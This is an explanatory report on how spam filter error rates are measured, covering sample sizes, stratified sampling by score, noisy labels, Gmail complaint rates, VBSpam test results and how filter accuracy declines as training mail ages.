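False positives are also rare among the messages in the junk folders. On the example day, a grader who judges 1,000 random inbox messages can expect to find about 29 spam messages, enough to estimate the volume of delivered spam to within about 36%. The junk folders hold 588,000 spam messages and 400 legitimate ones, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain an average of 0.68 legitimate messages, and about half of such samples would contain none.

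### How many messages a tester needs

Suppose a tester could draw messages known to be legitimate and check what the filter did with each. The number needed depends on the error rate *r* and on the acceptable margin *d*, as a fraction of that rate. At the usual 95% confidence level:

- messages needed = 1.96² × (1 − *r*) / (*r* × *d*²)

To estimate a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value (0.08% to 0.12%), the tester needs about 96,000 legitimate messages. Estimating a false-negative rate of 2% with the same relative margin takes only about 4,700 spam messages. Both samples contain roughly 95 errors, because the margin depends almost entirely on the number of errors found. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, finding that many errors takes about 960,000 legitimate messages.

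A test that finds no errors gives only an upper limit on the true error rate. If the true rate were 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 legitimate messages would still contain no errors about 5% of the time, so finding none means the rate is probably below 0.1%. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of messages.

Microsoft's *Why you need large data sets to measure yourself effectively* turns this into a rule for estimating the rate itself. To measure a rate of 1 in 2,500, it advises testing three times 2,500 messages, or 7,500, and says that finding three errors confirms the rate. But three errors in 7,500 messages are compatible with any rate between about 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 860. A test of that size can rule out a higher rate if it finds no errors, but it is far too small to estimate the rate. The post is more convincing about the limits of small tests. A filter with a true rate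 of 1 in 2,500 has a 37% chance of making no errors on 2,500 messages and a 26% chance of making at least two. If the true rate is 1 in 250,000, a test of 2,500 messages has only about a 1% chance of finding any error (the post says 10%).

Comparing two filters on spam is easier. In a post on spam effectiveness, Zink calculates that if one filter catches 97.7% of spam and another catches 98.2%, a tester would need 164,002 messages to be sure which is better. That figure uses the margin of error for an evenly split poll, which is much wider than the margin for rates near 98%. About 14,000 messages would be enough to tell the two filters apart.

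All these numbers assume that errors are independent, but in real mail they are not. A filter that blocks a school's newsletter may hide hundreds of copies through one mistake. If errors typically came in batches of ten, the 96 errors in the large sample would represent about ten separate mistakes, and the margin of error would widen from a fifth of the rate to about three fifths. It helps to sample over several weeks and to count errors both per mailing and per copy.

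### Sampling by score band

An operator can find more false positives with the same amount of grading by looking just above the threshold, where the legitimate messages that a filter hides usually score. The operator can divide the hidden mail into bands by score and sample each band separately, a method called stratified sampling. Suppose the 588,400 hidden messages on the example day fall into three bands, and graders judge 1,000 from each.

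| Score band | Messages | Legitimate messages (unknown to the operator) | Judged | Legitimate messages found | Each one found stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 20,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 15 | 20 |
| Middle | 100,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Highest | 468,400 | 20 | 1,000 | 0 | 468.4 |

The graders judged one message in 20 in the lowest band but only one in about 468 in the highest, so the operator has to weight each find accordingly:

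- estimated hidden legitimate mail = sum over the bands of (messages in the band × share of the judged messages that were legitimate)

Here that is 15 × 20 + 1 × 100 + 0, or 400. Without the weights, the operator would extrapolate from 16 legitimate messages among the 3,000 judged and estimate that about 3,100 of the hidden messages were legitimate, nearly eight times too many. To calculate the false-positive rate, the operator also needs the number of legitimate messages delivered, which they can estimate by sampling the inbox. In this example it is 399,600, so the rate is 400 divided by 400,000, or 0.1%.

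This sample's estimate is closer to the true 400 than most would be. Repeated samples of the same design would typically miss by about 150 in either direction, compared with about 280 for a simple random sample of 3,000 hidden messages. A simple random sample would need about 10,000 judgments to do as well. The highest band remains a weak point, because a single legitimate message found there would more than double the estimate, while finding none in 1,000 rules out only a total above about 1,400 in that band. An operator who skipped the band because its scores looked conclusive would miss a fault that gave some company's invoices the highest possible score.

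### When the labels are wrong

*Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) cites error rates of 3% to 7% for people who classify messages on request, far higher than those of a good filter. If graders judged all the mail on the example day and got 5% of each kind wrong at random, they would label 29,400 of the hidden spam messages as legitimate, and the measured false-positive rate would be about 7.3% instead of 0.1%. A second round of grading, limited to the apparent false positives, would still leave about 1,470 mislabelled spam messages and only 361 real false positives. In a sample by score band, one careless label in the highest band adds 468 errors that the filter did not make.

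In theory, the tester can correct for the graders' errors with simple arithmetic if those errors are unrelated to the filter's and the tester knows how common they are. But a small mistake about the graders' error rate can make the result very inaccurate. If the filter is wrong 0.5% of the time and the graders are wrong 5.8% of the time, a tester who believes the graders' rate is 6% would calculate a filter error rate of less than 0.3%. The errors are also likely to be related, since a message that confuses a person may confuse a filter too.

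Cormack and Kołcz measured how much bad labels distort results. They used 80,476 messages from the public TREC collection, which the organisers had already labelled carefully. Volunteers on the web had also labelled these messages for the SpamOrHam project. For each message, the researchers used one volunteer's label to train the filters and another's to score them. The two labels differed for about 10% of the messages, which implies that each volunteer was wrong about 5% of the time. The researchers defined a message's true label as the one most such volunteers would give it. They set the threshold of each of the 17 filters so that its two error rates were equal.

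| Labels used to score the filters | Best filter's error | Worst filter's error |
|---|---|---|
| A second volunteer's | 6.76% | 9.71% |
| TREC organisers' | 1.82% | 5.99% |
| Combined verdict of the filters | 0.85% | 5.37% |

The volunteers' labels made the best filter's error rate look about eight times as high as the combined labels did. They also hid most of the difference between filters. The worst filter seemed to make only 1.4 times as many errors as the best with the volunteers' labels, but 6.3 times as many with the combined labels. Even the organisers' careful labels could mislead. The filter with the lowest error rate in all three rows tied for eighth by the area above its ROC curve with the organisers' labels, but came first with the combined ones.

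The researchers made the combined labels without anyone rereading the messages. They converted each filter's scores to a common scale and fed them into another learning program, which set how much weight each filter got. They then did the same with 198,574 messages that users of a large email provider had received and labelled. Bogofilter's lam%, which combines its two error rates, was 4.49% when measured against the users' labels and 1.07% against the combined ones.

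Lower error rates alone don't prove that the combined labels are better, because labels made from the filters' verdicts will naturally agree with the filters. So the researchers also compared pairs of label sets, using only the messages on which the two sets disagreed, and checked which set agreed more often with an independent third judge. The third judge doesn't have to be more accurate than either set, only more accurate than chance. With the volunteers' labels as the judge, the best single filter was more accurate than the organisers. The combined labels were clearly more accurate than that filter when the organisers' labels were the judge, but there was no significant difference between them when the volunteers' labels were used instead.

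An operator can use the same approach to compare an old and a new version of a filter, by running both on the same mail and asking people to judge only the messages the two versions classify differently. In the study, this approach separated 122 of the 136 possible pairs of filters when a volunteer's labels were used to judge the disagreements. It ranks filters but doesn't give their error rates.

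Cormack and Kołcz warn that the combined labels may partly reflect "group think", because all the filters relied on the text of the message. If every filter wrongly marks the same invoice as spam, the combined label will also be spam and the test will count no error. The rates in the table's last row may therefore be too low. They are also far from the rates at which most people run filters. Even the lowest, 0.85%, is more than eight times a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so the study gives little reason to think combined labels are accurate enough to measure false positives that rare. For those, it is safer to have several people, including the recipient if possible, check each apparent false positive.

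### Measuring every day

A careful one-off study goes out of date. Zink complained that published results circulate long after the test, while spam keeps changing. The measuring system Zink designed for Microsoft had to run continuously and automatically, not interfere with legitimate mail, cover enough mail for meaningful statistics, and keep working as volumes grew. It also needed a stored history, because one day's figure is hard to interpret without earlier ones. Someone also had to be responsible for explaining any dip in the figures.

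Leaving live mail untouched took an unexpected amount of work. Microsoft's *The nuances of measuring spam effectiveness, part 3* describes copying live messages to a parallel set of filters, which classify the copies and then discard them while the originals continue as usual. Because the copies reach those filters from an internal machine, the software has to recover the address of the server that originally sent each message. Otherwise, every check on the sender's reputation would use the wrong address. The company also has to configure and maintain a second kind of filter that delivers no mail.

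For false positives, Zink added that the method should not depend on examining the mail afterwards. This lets the operator measure large volumes of mail and avoids the privacy problem, but it rules out human graders and leaves only labels from trusted-sender lists. False positive rates based on those labels can show that the true rate has changed, even though their level is unreliable. Having people grade a small sample by hand every few months would show roughly how far off the level is.

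### Complaint rates and Gmail's 0.3% limit

The complaint rate is the live measurement that senders see most often. Google calls it the spam rate and reports it in Postmaster Tools. It is the percentage of a sender's messages delivered to the inboxes of "engaged" recipients that those recipients then mark as spam. Google's guidelines tell senders to keep it below 0.3%. Validity puts the average across the senders it tracked in 2025 at 0.06%, and says that providers now expect less than 0.1%.

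A complaint rate is the number of "spam" clicks divided by one sender's delivered mail, whether or not that mail is spam. It leaves out everything the filter stopped, so it is not a false-negative rate, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a sender mails 100,000 people who never asked to hear from it. Gmail delivers 10,000 of the messages to inboxes and sends the rest to junk folders, and 20 recipients click "spam". The false-negative rate for this mailing is 10% and the complaint rate is 0.2%. If the filter then fails completely and delivers all 100,000, and people complain at the same rate, there will be 200 clicks. The false-negative rate will rise to 100%, but the complaint rate will still be 0.2%, which is within Google's limit.

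Google explains that a sender's high complaint rate may suddenly drop to zero once Gmail starts sending most of that sender's messages to junk folders, because few recipients still see them in the inbox to report. A low rate may therefore mean either that people want the sender's mail or that the filter already hides it.

Complaints have a larger role in the Gmail Verified Sender Program, which Google scheduled to open on September 8, 2026 to US candidates, parties and other registered political committees. Horne (2026) reported in *Gmail is making it harder to ignore political fundraising emails* that members can avoid Gmail's usual spam filtering. They must verify their identity, authenticate their mail and keep their spam rate below 0.3% on a 14-day average. If a committee breaks the rules, Google can suspend it for seven days or remove it permanently, and its mail then goes back through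 standard filtering.

It is unclear how complete the exemption is. In a pilot from September 2022 to January 2023, members' bulk mail skipped ordinary spam detection and Gmail relied on recipients' feedback, according to CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails* (2026). Google's rules for the new programme don't repeat that description. Mailgun's *Verified, not invited* points out that the rules never explain what happens to a member's message that the filter would otherwise have caught, though the return to standard filtering after a suspension implies that members are treated differently.

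This mail needs to be counted separately when measuring Gmail's errors. If recipients consider a committee's appeals to be spam and Gmail delivers them under the programme, they are false negatives for the mail system as a whole, but they are little evidence of how well the filter recognises spam. An exempt committee's complaint rate also isn't comparable with an ordinary sender's, because the ordinary sender's rate leaves out the messages that the filter hid, which are probably the ones most likely to annoy people, while the committee's would include them. The 0.3% limit also allows a lot of unwanted mail. If one in twenty people who regard a message as spam reports it, a committee could stay just under the limit while almost 6% of its readers considered its mail spam.

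### What inbox placement measures

Companies that send marketing mail track the share of their messages that reaches the inbox. Validity measures this with seed addresses, which are test mailboxes at many providers. Its customers include these addresses in a campaign, and Validity's software checks where each copy ends up. In 2025, 87.2% of the test messages worldwide reached the inbox, about half of the rest went to spam folders, and the others never arrived. At Gmail, 89.8% reached the inbox.

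Unlike asking recipients, this method can detect mail that a server refused, because the sender knows what it sent. But the result doesn't show that filters hide nearly 13% of legitimate mail. Nobody reads the seed mailboxes, so nobody has judged whether the messages were wanted, and some of the campaigns may belong in the spam folder. The sample consists of bulk mail from Validity customers who agreed to share their data, and contains no mail between friends or colleagues. A filter that considers how a recipient has treated a sender's earlier mail may also handle a test mailbox differently from a real one. Some of the missing messages may only have been delayed, because Validity counts mail that providers deferred as "missing", along with mail they blocked.

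Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Alaa, in *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says*, reports that placement at Gmail dropped from 90.97% in the first quarter of 2026 to 81.57% in the third, so the share of test messages that missed the inbox doubled from about 9% to 18%. Gmail's false-positive rate for marketing mail rose sharply if people wanted these campaigns, but its false-negative rate fell if Gmail had become better at recognising unwanted ones. The senders may also have changed what they sent, or how often. Choosing between these explanations would require recipients to judge a sample of the affected messages.

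## What independent tests of email filters measure

Each operator measures its filter on its own mail with its own labels, so a buyer can't fairly compare two operators' figures. An outside tester can send the same messages to every product. Virus Bulletin, a security testing organisation, does this in a long-running test called VBSpam. In 2026 it added a second test, for products that filter mail after Microsoft 365 has filtered it.

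### How VBSpam runs

Virus Bulletin's VBSpam test runs all year, but only four periods of about two weeks count towards published results. According to *VBSpam methodology*, the spam comes from Virus Bulletin's own honeypots and from live feeds from outside suppliers such as Project Honey Pot. The legitimate mail comes from email discussion lists and is mostly in English, with opt-in newsletters as a separate category. Virus Bulletin uses only real messages. It forwards each one to all the products in parallel, soon after it arrives, and records whether each product treats it as spam.

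Virus Bulletin replaces any mention of the honeypot's address in its test messages, which can break the digital signature that shows which domain sent the message. A phishing message sent through a reputable company's servers may therefore look more suspicious to a filter in the test than to a real recipient's filter.

### What the final score weighs

Virus Bulletin combines both kinds of error into a final score. With FP for the number of discussion-list messages a product hides and N for the number of newsletters it hides:

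- weighted false-positive rate = (FP + 0.2 × min(N, 0.2 × all newsletters)) / (all discussion-list messages + 0.2 × all newsletters)
- final score = catch rate − 5 × weighted false-positive rate

A hidden newsletter counts a fifth as much as a hidden discussion-list message, and once a product has hidden a fifth of the newsletters, hiding more doesn't lower its score. Spam that some people might want also counts a fifth as much as other spam. A product earns the VBSpam award if it scores at least 98 and returns mail quickly enough. The higher award, VBSpam+, requires a catch rate of at least 99.5%, no hidden discussion-list mail, and no more than 2.5% of newsletters hidden.

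The weight of five applies to error rates, so how bad it makes one hidden message compared with one delivered spam message depends on the mix of mail. In the May 2026 round, *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) used 97,781 spam messages, 1,177 discussion-list messages and 53 newsletters. Hiding one discussion-list message lowered a product's score by 0.42 points, as much as delivering about 412 spam messages. On the example day, with 600,000 spam messages and 400,000 legitimate ones, the same weight would make a hidden message 7.5 times as bad as a delivered spam message. An operator who thinks it is 50 times as bad would need a weight of about 33.

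In May, nine of the eleven public products hid no discussion-list mail. But 1,177 messages are too few to show that a false-positive rate is below about 0.25%, and a filter with a true rate of 0.1% would have a 31% chance of hiding none. A single round is therefore a weak test of the strict VBSpam+ requirement.

### Results in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, Răileanu and Luca published results for ten full email security products and the open-source filter Rspamd. Six products earned the VBSpam+ award, including Bitdefender GravityZone Premium, which caught 99.994% of the spam and marked no legitimate mail as spam. Bluepex Mail Security, Coro Email Security and Zoho Mail earned the ordinary VBSpam award, and Rspamd Premium earned neither. Under the award criteria, all nine winners had final scores between 98 and 100.

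The differences further down can be much larger, as selected results from May show. Counts of missed spam are rounded.

| Product | Spam missed | Catch rate | Discussion-list mail hidden | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoSpamProxy | 12 | 99.988% | 0 | 99.988 |
| Bitdefender | 18 | 99.982% | 0 | 99.982 |
| Coro | 73 | 99.925% | 0 | 99.925 |
| Zoho Mail | 601 | 99.385% | 0 | 99.217 |
| Rspamd Premium | 6,883 | 92.960% | 2 | 92.118 |
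| Rspamd | 31,270 | 68.013% | 39 | 51.594 |

NoSpamProxy finished ahead of Bitdefender by about six messages in nearly 98,000, which could easily be chance. Zoho delivered 50 times as much spam as NoSpamProxy, although its catch rate was only 0.6 percentage points lower.

### Phishing that was hard to block

Răileanu and Luca describe three phishing messages from the third quarter that were hard for filters to detect. None had an attachment, and all three sent the reader to a website where the fraud became visible only later, if at all.

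- A Dutch message posing as an antivirus company warned of "631 dangerous viruses" and offered a 90% discount on renewal. Its links went through redirects whose final destination could change with the time or the reader's location.
- A German message about an unpaid invoice came through Amazon's email service with valid authentication. The linked page showed mostly decoy content while it checked the visitor's browser and time zone, and only then redirected to OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles.
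- A Romanian message posing as a bank told customers to renew their consent for online access. The link wrote a numerical internet address in an unusual format that simple filters may fail to read.

When the testers followed the Romanian link, it eventually led to Google. They judged that the message was an attempt to steal banking passwords, and thought the real page had expired or was showing harmless content to some visitors. Such a message is hard to label as well as block, because a person who checks the link may see nothing wrong. The three messages are examples and don't show how common such phishing is. Bitdefender caught 99.970% of the phishing in that round.

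### Comparing one quarter with another

Some products' scores vary much more between rounds than others'. Bitdefender's stayed between 99.979 and 99.994 in the five rounds from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. Coro, by contrast, caught 99.758% of the spam at the end of 2025 but marked 0.38% of the legitimate mail as spam, for a score of 97.884 (Virus Bulletin, 2025). In February 2026 it marked no legitimate mail as spam but caught only 92.759% of the spam. It earned VBSpam+ in May and the ordinary award in the third quarter.

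Whether such changes exceed sampling error depends on how clustered a filter's misses are. Virus Bulletin (2017) reported that a CYREN product had missed thousands of messages, mostly from a single Chinese-language campaign. The published results show similar clustering. Rspamd Premium's hourly catch rate in May had a standard deviation of 5.81 points, compared with the roughly 1.6 points expected if its misses had been independent.

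The table below compares May's catch rates with those that Răileanu and Luca reported for February. The first margin of error is calculated as if every message were independent. The second is based on the published hourly variation and the pessimistic assumption that a filter's results within a day all rise and fall together, which leaves only 15 or 16 independent observations per round.

| Product | February | May | Change in points | Margin, independent messages | Margin, independent days |
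|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 99.979% | 99.982% | +0.003 | ±0.014 | ±0.10 |
| Zoho Mail | 98.025% | 99.385% | +1.36 | ±0.12 | ±1.8 |
| Coro | 92.759% | 99.925% | +7.17 | ±0.20 | ±4.7 |
| Rspamd Premium | 98.484% | 92.960% | −5.52 | ±0.19 | ±3.0 |
| Rspamd | 75.199% | 68.013% | −7.19 | ±0.45 | ±6.6 |

Bitdefender's change is well within either margin. Zoho's improvement exceeds the first margin but not the second, so by the second it could be due to chance. The other three changes exceed both margins, though Rspamd's does so only narrowly. Rspamd's decline is clearer over a longer period, since it caught 91.003% of the spam in the second quarter of 2025, according to Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025).

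A change too large to be chance may still come from the mail rather than the product. Project Honey Pot supplied 46% of the spam in February and 79% in May, and Coro did better on that feed than on the others. Weighting Coro's February catch rates by May's mix of feeds raises its average from 92.8% to 94.9%, which accounts for about 2 of the 7 points it gained. The rest could reflect a better filter or easier spam within each feed. More than half of Coro's misses in February came from MXMailData, the smallest feed, where it caught only 56%. Most of the other products caught over 99% of the same messages, so Coro's poor result in February was largely due to the product rather than the mail.

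### The test of add-ons for Microsoft 365

The second test, VB ESA – M365, covers products that companies add to Microsoft 365's own filtering. Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026) reports on two, Coro Email Security and Elpha Secure, over the first half of August. Virus Bulletin first sets aside the messages that Microsoft 365 stopped, and scores the add-ons only on what was left:

- incremental detection rate = malicious messages the add-on stopped / malicious messages Microsoft 365 let through

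| Category | Messages sent | Let through by Microsoft 365 | Share let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spam feeds | 93,734 | 131 | 0.14% |
| Phishing | 9,725 | 4 | 0.04% |
| Malware | 1,013 | 21 | 2.1% |

Virus Bulletin warns against using these shares to judge Microsoft 365 in general. They come from one configuration, without Microsoft's extra-cost Defender for Office 365, and from a particular mix of mail.

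Coro's incremental detection rate for spam was 96% and Elpha's was 94%. These rates are based on 131 messages, so Coro must have caught 126 and Elpha 123, a difference of three messages in a test that sent more than 93,000. Even if Coro caught everything Elpha did plus three more, two equally good products would produce a split that one-sided a quarter of the time. The difference still affected the awards. The higher award requires 95%, or 125 messages, so Coro qualified with one to spare and Elpha fell two short.

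In May, however, Elpha did better, catching 107 of 108 messages while Coro caught 99, according to Virus Bulletin. If misses are independent, a gap of eight would be unlikely between equally good products. Over the two rounds together, Elpha caught 230 of 239 messages (96%) and Coro caught 225 (94%), the reverse of their August percentages. These results give a buyer little reason to prefer either product.

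The figures for phishing and malware are based on even fewer messages. In August, Coro stopped all four phishing messages and Elpha missed at least one, and a single miss lowers the rate by 25 points. In May, there was no phishing left for the add-ons to stop. Coro (2026) advertised a "100% detection rate against residual malware" in that round, but there were only six such messages. An add-on that stops only 61% of such malware would have about a 5% chance of stopping all six.

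### Which mail, and which products

Project Honey Pot supplied about 71% of the spam in the August add-on test and 84% in May, so the overall rate depends mostly on results for that feed. In May, Coro stopped 78 of the 81 leftover messages from Project Honey Pot (96%) but only 21 of the 27 from Abusix, another supplier (78%). If an organisation's spam is more like Abusix's, Coro might stop much less of it than the overall 92% suggests, though 27 messages are too few to estimate the difference.

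Spam from honeypots and legitimate mail from discussion lists are both unlikely to match what a particular organisation receives. Honeypots tend to miss targeted fraud. The mismatch may be worse for legitimate mail, because discussion lists don't carry receipts and other transaction messages, which filters are especially likely to hide. A product could therefore go years without hiding any discussion-list mail while still hiding its customers' invoices.

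Microsoft (2026) publishes a quarterly comparison of email security products, based on threats seen in real use. The comparison could cover attacks that never reach a honeypot, but Microsoft sells one of the products it compares.

Publication is also selective. In each of the first three VBSpam rounds of 2026, half of the products took part privately, and Virus Bulletin published nothing about their results. The nine awards among ten full products therefore give little indication of how many private ones would have earned one. Vendors also get weekly feedback outside the official periods, including copies of messages their products got wrong, so they can check a product's performance before going public and tune it to the test's feeds. Both practices probably make the published scores better than those of email filters in general.

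Virus Bulletin's rules prevent some of the worst selection by vendors. A vendor can't withdraw from a public test once the official period begins, and must enter a version that any customer could buy. Virus Bulletin published Coro's poor February result under these rules. The test methods are also public. Every product in a round receives the same messages, so differences in results can't come from one product having had easier spam. That makes VBSpam good for finding large gaps, such as the one between NoSpamProxy's 12 missed messages and Rspamd Premium's 6,883.

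Repeating the test also partly makes up for small samples, because many rounds together can establish a lower error rate than any single round could. By the end of 2025, Bitdefender had earned VBSpam+ in every round for ten years, according to Virus Bulletin. At four rounds a year and roughly 1,000 legitimate messages a round, that would be about 40,000 messages without a false positive, enough to put the average false positive rate for this kind of mail below about 0.01%.

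The tests therefore help buyers most in ruling out weak products. To choose between two strong ones, an organisation needs to compare them on its own mail.

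## How accuracy falls as a filter ages

Testing filters on an organisation's own mail shows a buyer how accurate they are this month, but not how long they will stay accurate while relying on what they learned from older mail. Researchers' estimates of the loss range from a tenfold rise in error within six months to no clear change over most of a year. Differences between mailboxes may explain some of this range, but some experiments also changed the source of the mail along with its date, so their results don't isolate the effect of age.

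### One test month, older and older training mail

Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, split about eight months of one person's mail (8,017 legitimate messages and 151,983 spam messages) by date into eight sets of about a month each. The most recent set was the test. They trained one copy of a filter on the month just before it, another copy on the month before that, and so on back to mail about seven months old. Every copy classified the same messages, so no copy could do worse because its test month had harder spam. A copy trained on six-month-old mail shows roughly what would happen if an operator trained a filter and then didn't update it for six months.

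The filter used logistic regression on four-character sequences from the start of each message. The researchers measured its error by the area above the ROC curve, which was 0.02% with the newest training mail. It rose to 0.2% with mail from the sixth month back, but was only 0.1% with mail from the seventh. The error was therefore five to ten times as high with the older mail, but it did not rise steadily, perhaps because each copy of the filter was trained on a single month's mail and some months' mail is better for training. The area doesn't measure how much more spam would get through at a threshold that an operator might choose.

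The researchers repeated the experiment on a second mailbox, from a French-speaking country, whose owner subscribed to many newsletters and discussion lists. The error there rose only from about 0.015% to 0.025% over most of a year. The confidence interval ran from about 0.005% to 0.05% throughout, so the data are compatible with no ageing. Two mailboxes and one type of filter are too few to say which result is more typical.

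### When fresh training mail makes things worse

Operators often have fresh examples of only one kind of mail. Honeypots supply new spam every day, but somebody has to label new legitimate mail. In the first mailbox, a filter trained on new spam and old legitimate mail did much worse than one trained on old mail of both kinds, despite its newer spam. The false-positive rate rose sharply even when the legitimate mail was only a month or two old, while the false-negative rate fell almost to zero. With old spam and new legitimate mail, the opposite happened.

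All the new messages in the filter's training mail were spam, so it learned to treat newness as a sign of spam. Every message in the test month was new.

Most of the clues to a message's age were in its headers, the lines that record when and how it travelled. When Martins da Cruz and Cormack removed the headers completely, mixing ages began to help, but the overall error rose about tenfold because the filter had lost so much other information. Removing only the explicit dates made no measurable difference. To find the other clues, the researchers trained the filter to separate the newest training month from the oldest and looked at which features it used. They found:

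- time-zone codes that change with daylight saving time
- names of mail servers, and settings of their software, that administrators had changed over the months
- message identifiers that computers generate from the clock
- dates in the text of replies, in lines such as "On Tue, 31 Mar 2009, Joe Denver wrote"
- seasonal phrases, such as thanks for a great 2006

After the researchers removed these clues, a filter trained on new spam and new legitimate mail was as accurate as before. One trained on old spam and new legitimate mail was now nearly as accurate, and much more accurate than one trained on old mail of both kinds. Most of the accuracy lost by mixing old and new mail had therefore come from details unrelated to whether a message is spam.

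In one run on the second mailbox, 26 of the 60 legitimate messages that the filter hid were newsletters from the *New York Times*, CBS, CNN and Fox News. The researchers linked these errors to the month when the recipient had subscribed. The errors came from a change in one person's reading habits rather than from anything spammers did.

The researchers also tried adding newer mail to the training set while keeping the old. Adding both spam and legitimate mail worked best. Adding only one kind still reduced the overall error, but it raised the error rate for the other kind. An operator who updates a filter only with honeypot spam should therefore watch for a rise in hidden legitimate mail.

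### Old filters on new spam

If a filter catches less spam each year, spammers may be using new tricks or may have gone back to old ones that the filter never handled well. Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, distinguished between these explanations by running six SpamAssassin versions released from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages. The messages came from the Spam Archive, which Bruce Guenter has collected in spam traps since 1998.

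SpamAssassin suits this method because its developers write rules for particular tricks. Each release adds some rules and drops others, so the releases provide a dated record of the tricks spammers were using. If an old rule still matches new spam, the trick has lasted, whereas a rule that matches only old spam describes a trick spammers have abandoned. For each rule, the researchers compared the share of spam it matched before and after the release that introduced it.

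| What the rule looks for | Release | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Outlook message identifier | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer named like a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |

Spammers can easily stop writing subject lines in capitals, but it is harder for them to stop sending from home connections if they rely on hijacked home computers. This may be why sending from home connections became more common after SpamAssassin began checking for it.

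A trick's decline after a filter's release doesn't prove that the release caused it. Disguising words with HTML code, for example, began to decline at the end of 2003, but SpamAssassin had no rules for it until June 2004. Calais Guerra and colleagues take the decline as a sign that filters made spammers abandon the trick. If so, the decline must have started because of other filters.

The researchers also grouped the messages by which releases caught them at the default threshold. This report adds the group names and the last row, a weighted average, to their figures.

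| Group of spam | Share of archive | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar to every release | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Caught from 2007 | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Caught only in 2009 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Missed by most releases | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| All spam | 100% | 30% | 39% | 35% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

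The 2002 release caught about 30% of the archive and the 2009 release about 87%. Much of the difference comes from the two groups of spam that only later releases caught. The oldest release still caught more than half of the familiar spam, which made up about a fifth of the spam arriving in 2010.

Newer releases can also miss spam that older ones caught. The spam that most releases missed was common before 2002 and then became rare. The 2007 release caught a third of it and the 2009 release caught none, probably because developers had little reason to keep rules for spam they hardly saw. By 2010 it was becoming slightly more common again. In that year the newest release matched the most rules on only 60% of the spam, and an older release did better on the rest. The researchers suggest combining old and new filters, because some spammers are slow to change their methods.

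The catch rates are lower than those of a working SpamAssassin installation because the researchers used only the rules that examine the message and turned off checks of outside blacklists. The archive also contains no legitimate mail, so the experiment could not show whether some of the improvement between 2002 and 2009 came with more false positives.

### A different year or a different mailbox?

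Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *A review of spam email detection*, trained filters on five public collections and tested each filter on the other collections. They report error rates of up to 48.81% in the abstract. The experiment changed both the age and the source of the mail, so these errors can't be attributed to the filters' age alone.

The oldest collection, Ling-Spam, dates from 2000, and its legitimate mail comes from a mailing list for linguists. One filter trained on it used Naive Bayes with a weighting that favours distinctive words. The filter's results on the five collections are below. The false-negative rates are calculated from the published accuracy, false-positive rate and message counts.

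| Tested on | Date | Spam share | Overall error | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | 2000 | 17% | 0.86% | 0.00% | 5% |
| SpamAssassin | 2002–2006 | 31% | 25.46% | 30.75% | 14% |
| Enron-Spam | 2006 | 43% | 18.17% | 11.54% | 27% |
| TREC07 | 2007 | 67% | 24.55% | 20.76% | 26% |
| CSDMC | 2010 | 32% | 25.19% | 27.05% | 21% |

The overall error was highest on the collection closest in time, whereas errors should grow down the table if age were the main cause. More likely, the filter learned to recognise linguists' mail as legitimate and mistook other people's ordinary mail for spam.

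According to the paper's text, this filter's error rose from 0.86% to between 5.95% and 48.81%, but the tables show a rise to between 18.17% and 25.46%. The wider range comes from the four filters trained on the other collections and tested on Ling-Spam. Their test mail, from 2000, was older than their training mail, which was as late as 2010, so those tests can't show how a filter ages. The text also gives 83.25% as the highest false-positive rate, but the tables include a rate of 86.83% for a simpler version of the Ling-Spam filter tested on CSDMC.

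In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Jáñez-Martino and colleagues took all the test mail from one source. They ran 20 filters, four trained on each of the five collections, on English spam from Guenter's archive for 2010 and 2018. Eight of the 20 caught a larger share of the 2018 spam than of the 2010 spam. All four filters trained on TREC07 improved, one from 86.38% to 97.23%, while all four trained on CSDMC got worse. But the improvement may mean little, because the archive has no legitimate mail and a filter that flags nearly everything will do well on it. The filter that caught 97.23% had also marked between 27% and 74% of the legitimate mail in the other four collections as spam.

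Limiting the test to English also removed what may have been the biggest change in the archive, the fall in English's share of spam from 76% in 2010 to 18% in 2018.

Pairing new spam with old legitimate mail causes a different problem. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda's *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam* (2018) paired each year of Guenter's spam from 2000 to 2016 with the same legitimate Enron mail, from around 2001. The filter trained on spam from 2000 became much less accurate after 2001, though it had few spam messages to learn from. Filters trained on spam from 2005, 2010 and 2015 stayed accurate across all the years. But a filter trained on all the years relied heavily on character encodings as signs of spam, and on the names "dave" and "daren" as signs of legitimate mail. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda suggests that the Enron mail may be too old to contain those encodings. If so,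 the filters were partly separating new mail from old, the same mistake that Martins da Cruz and Cormack had found. In this design, that mistake makes a filter look as if it hardly ages.

The same doubt applies to a more recent result. *AURA* (2026) presents an email threat detector and tests it on Guenter's spam from each year between 2015 and 2025, again with Enron's legitimate mail. It reports F1, which combines the catch rate with the share of flagged mail that is spam. F1 was lowest for 2019, at 0.9123, and stayed above 0.9220 from 2020 onwards. The score did not decline steadily, but false positives on current mail could easily have risen without lowering it, because legitimate mail from 2025 looks very different from Enron's.

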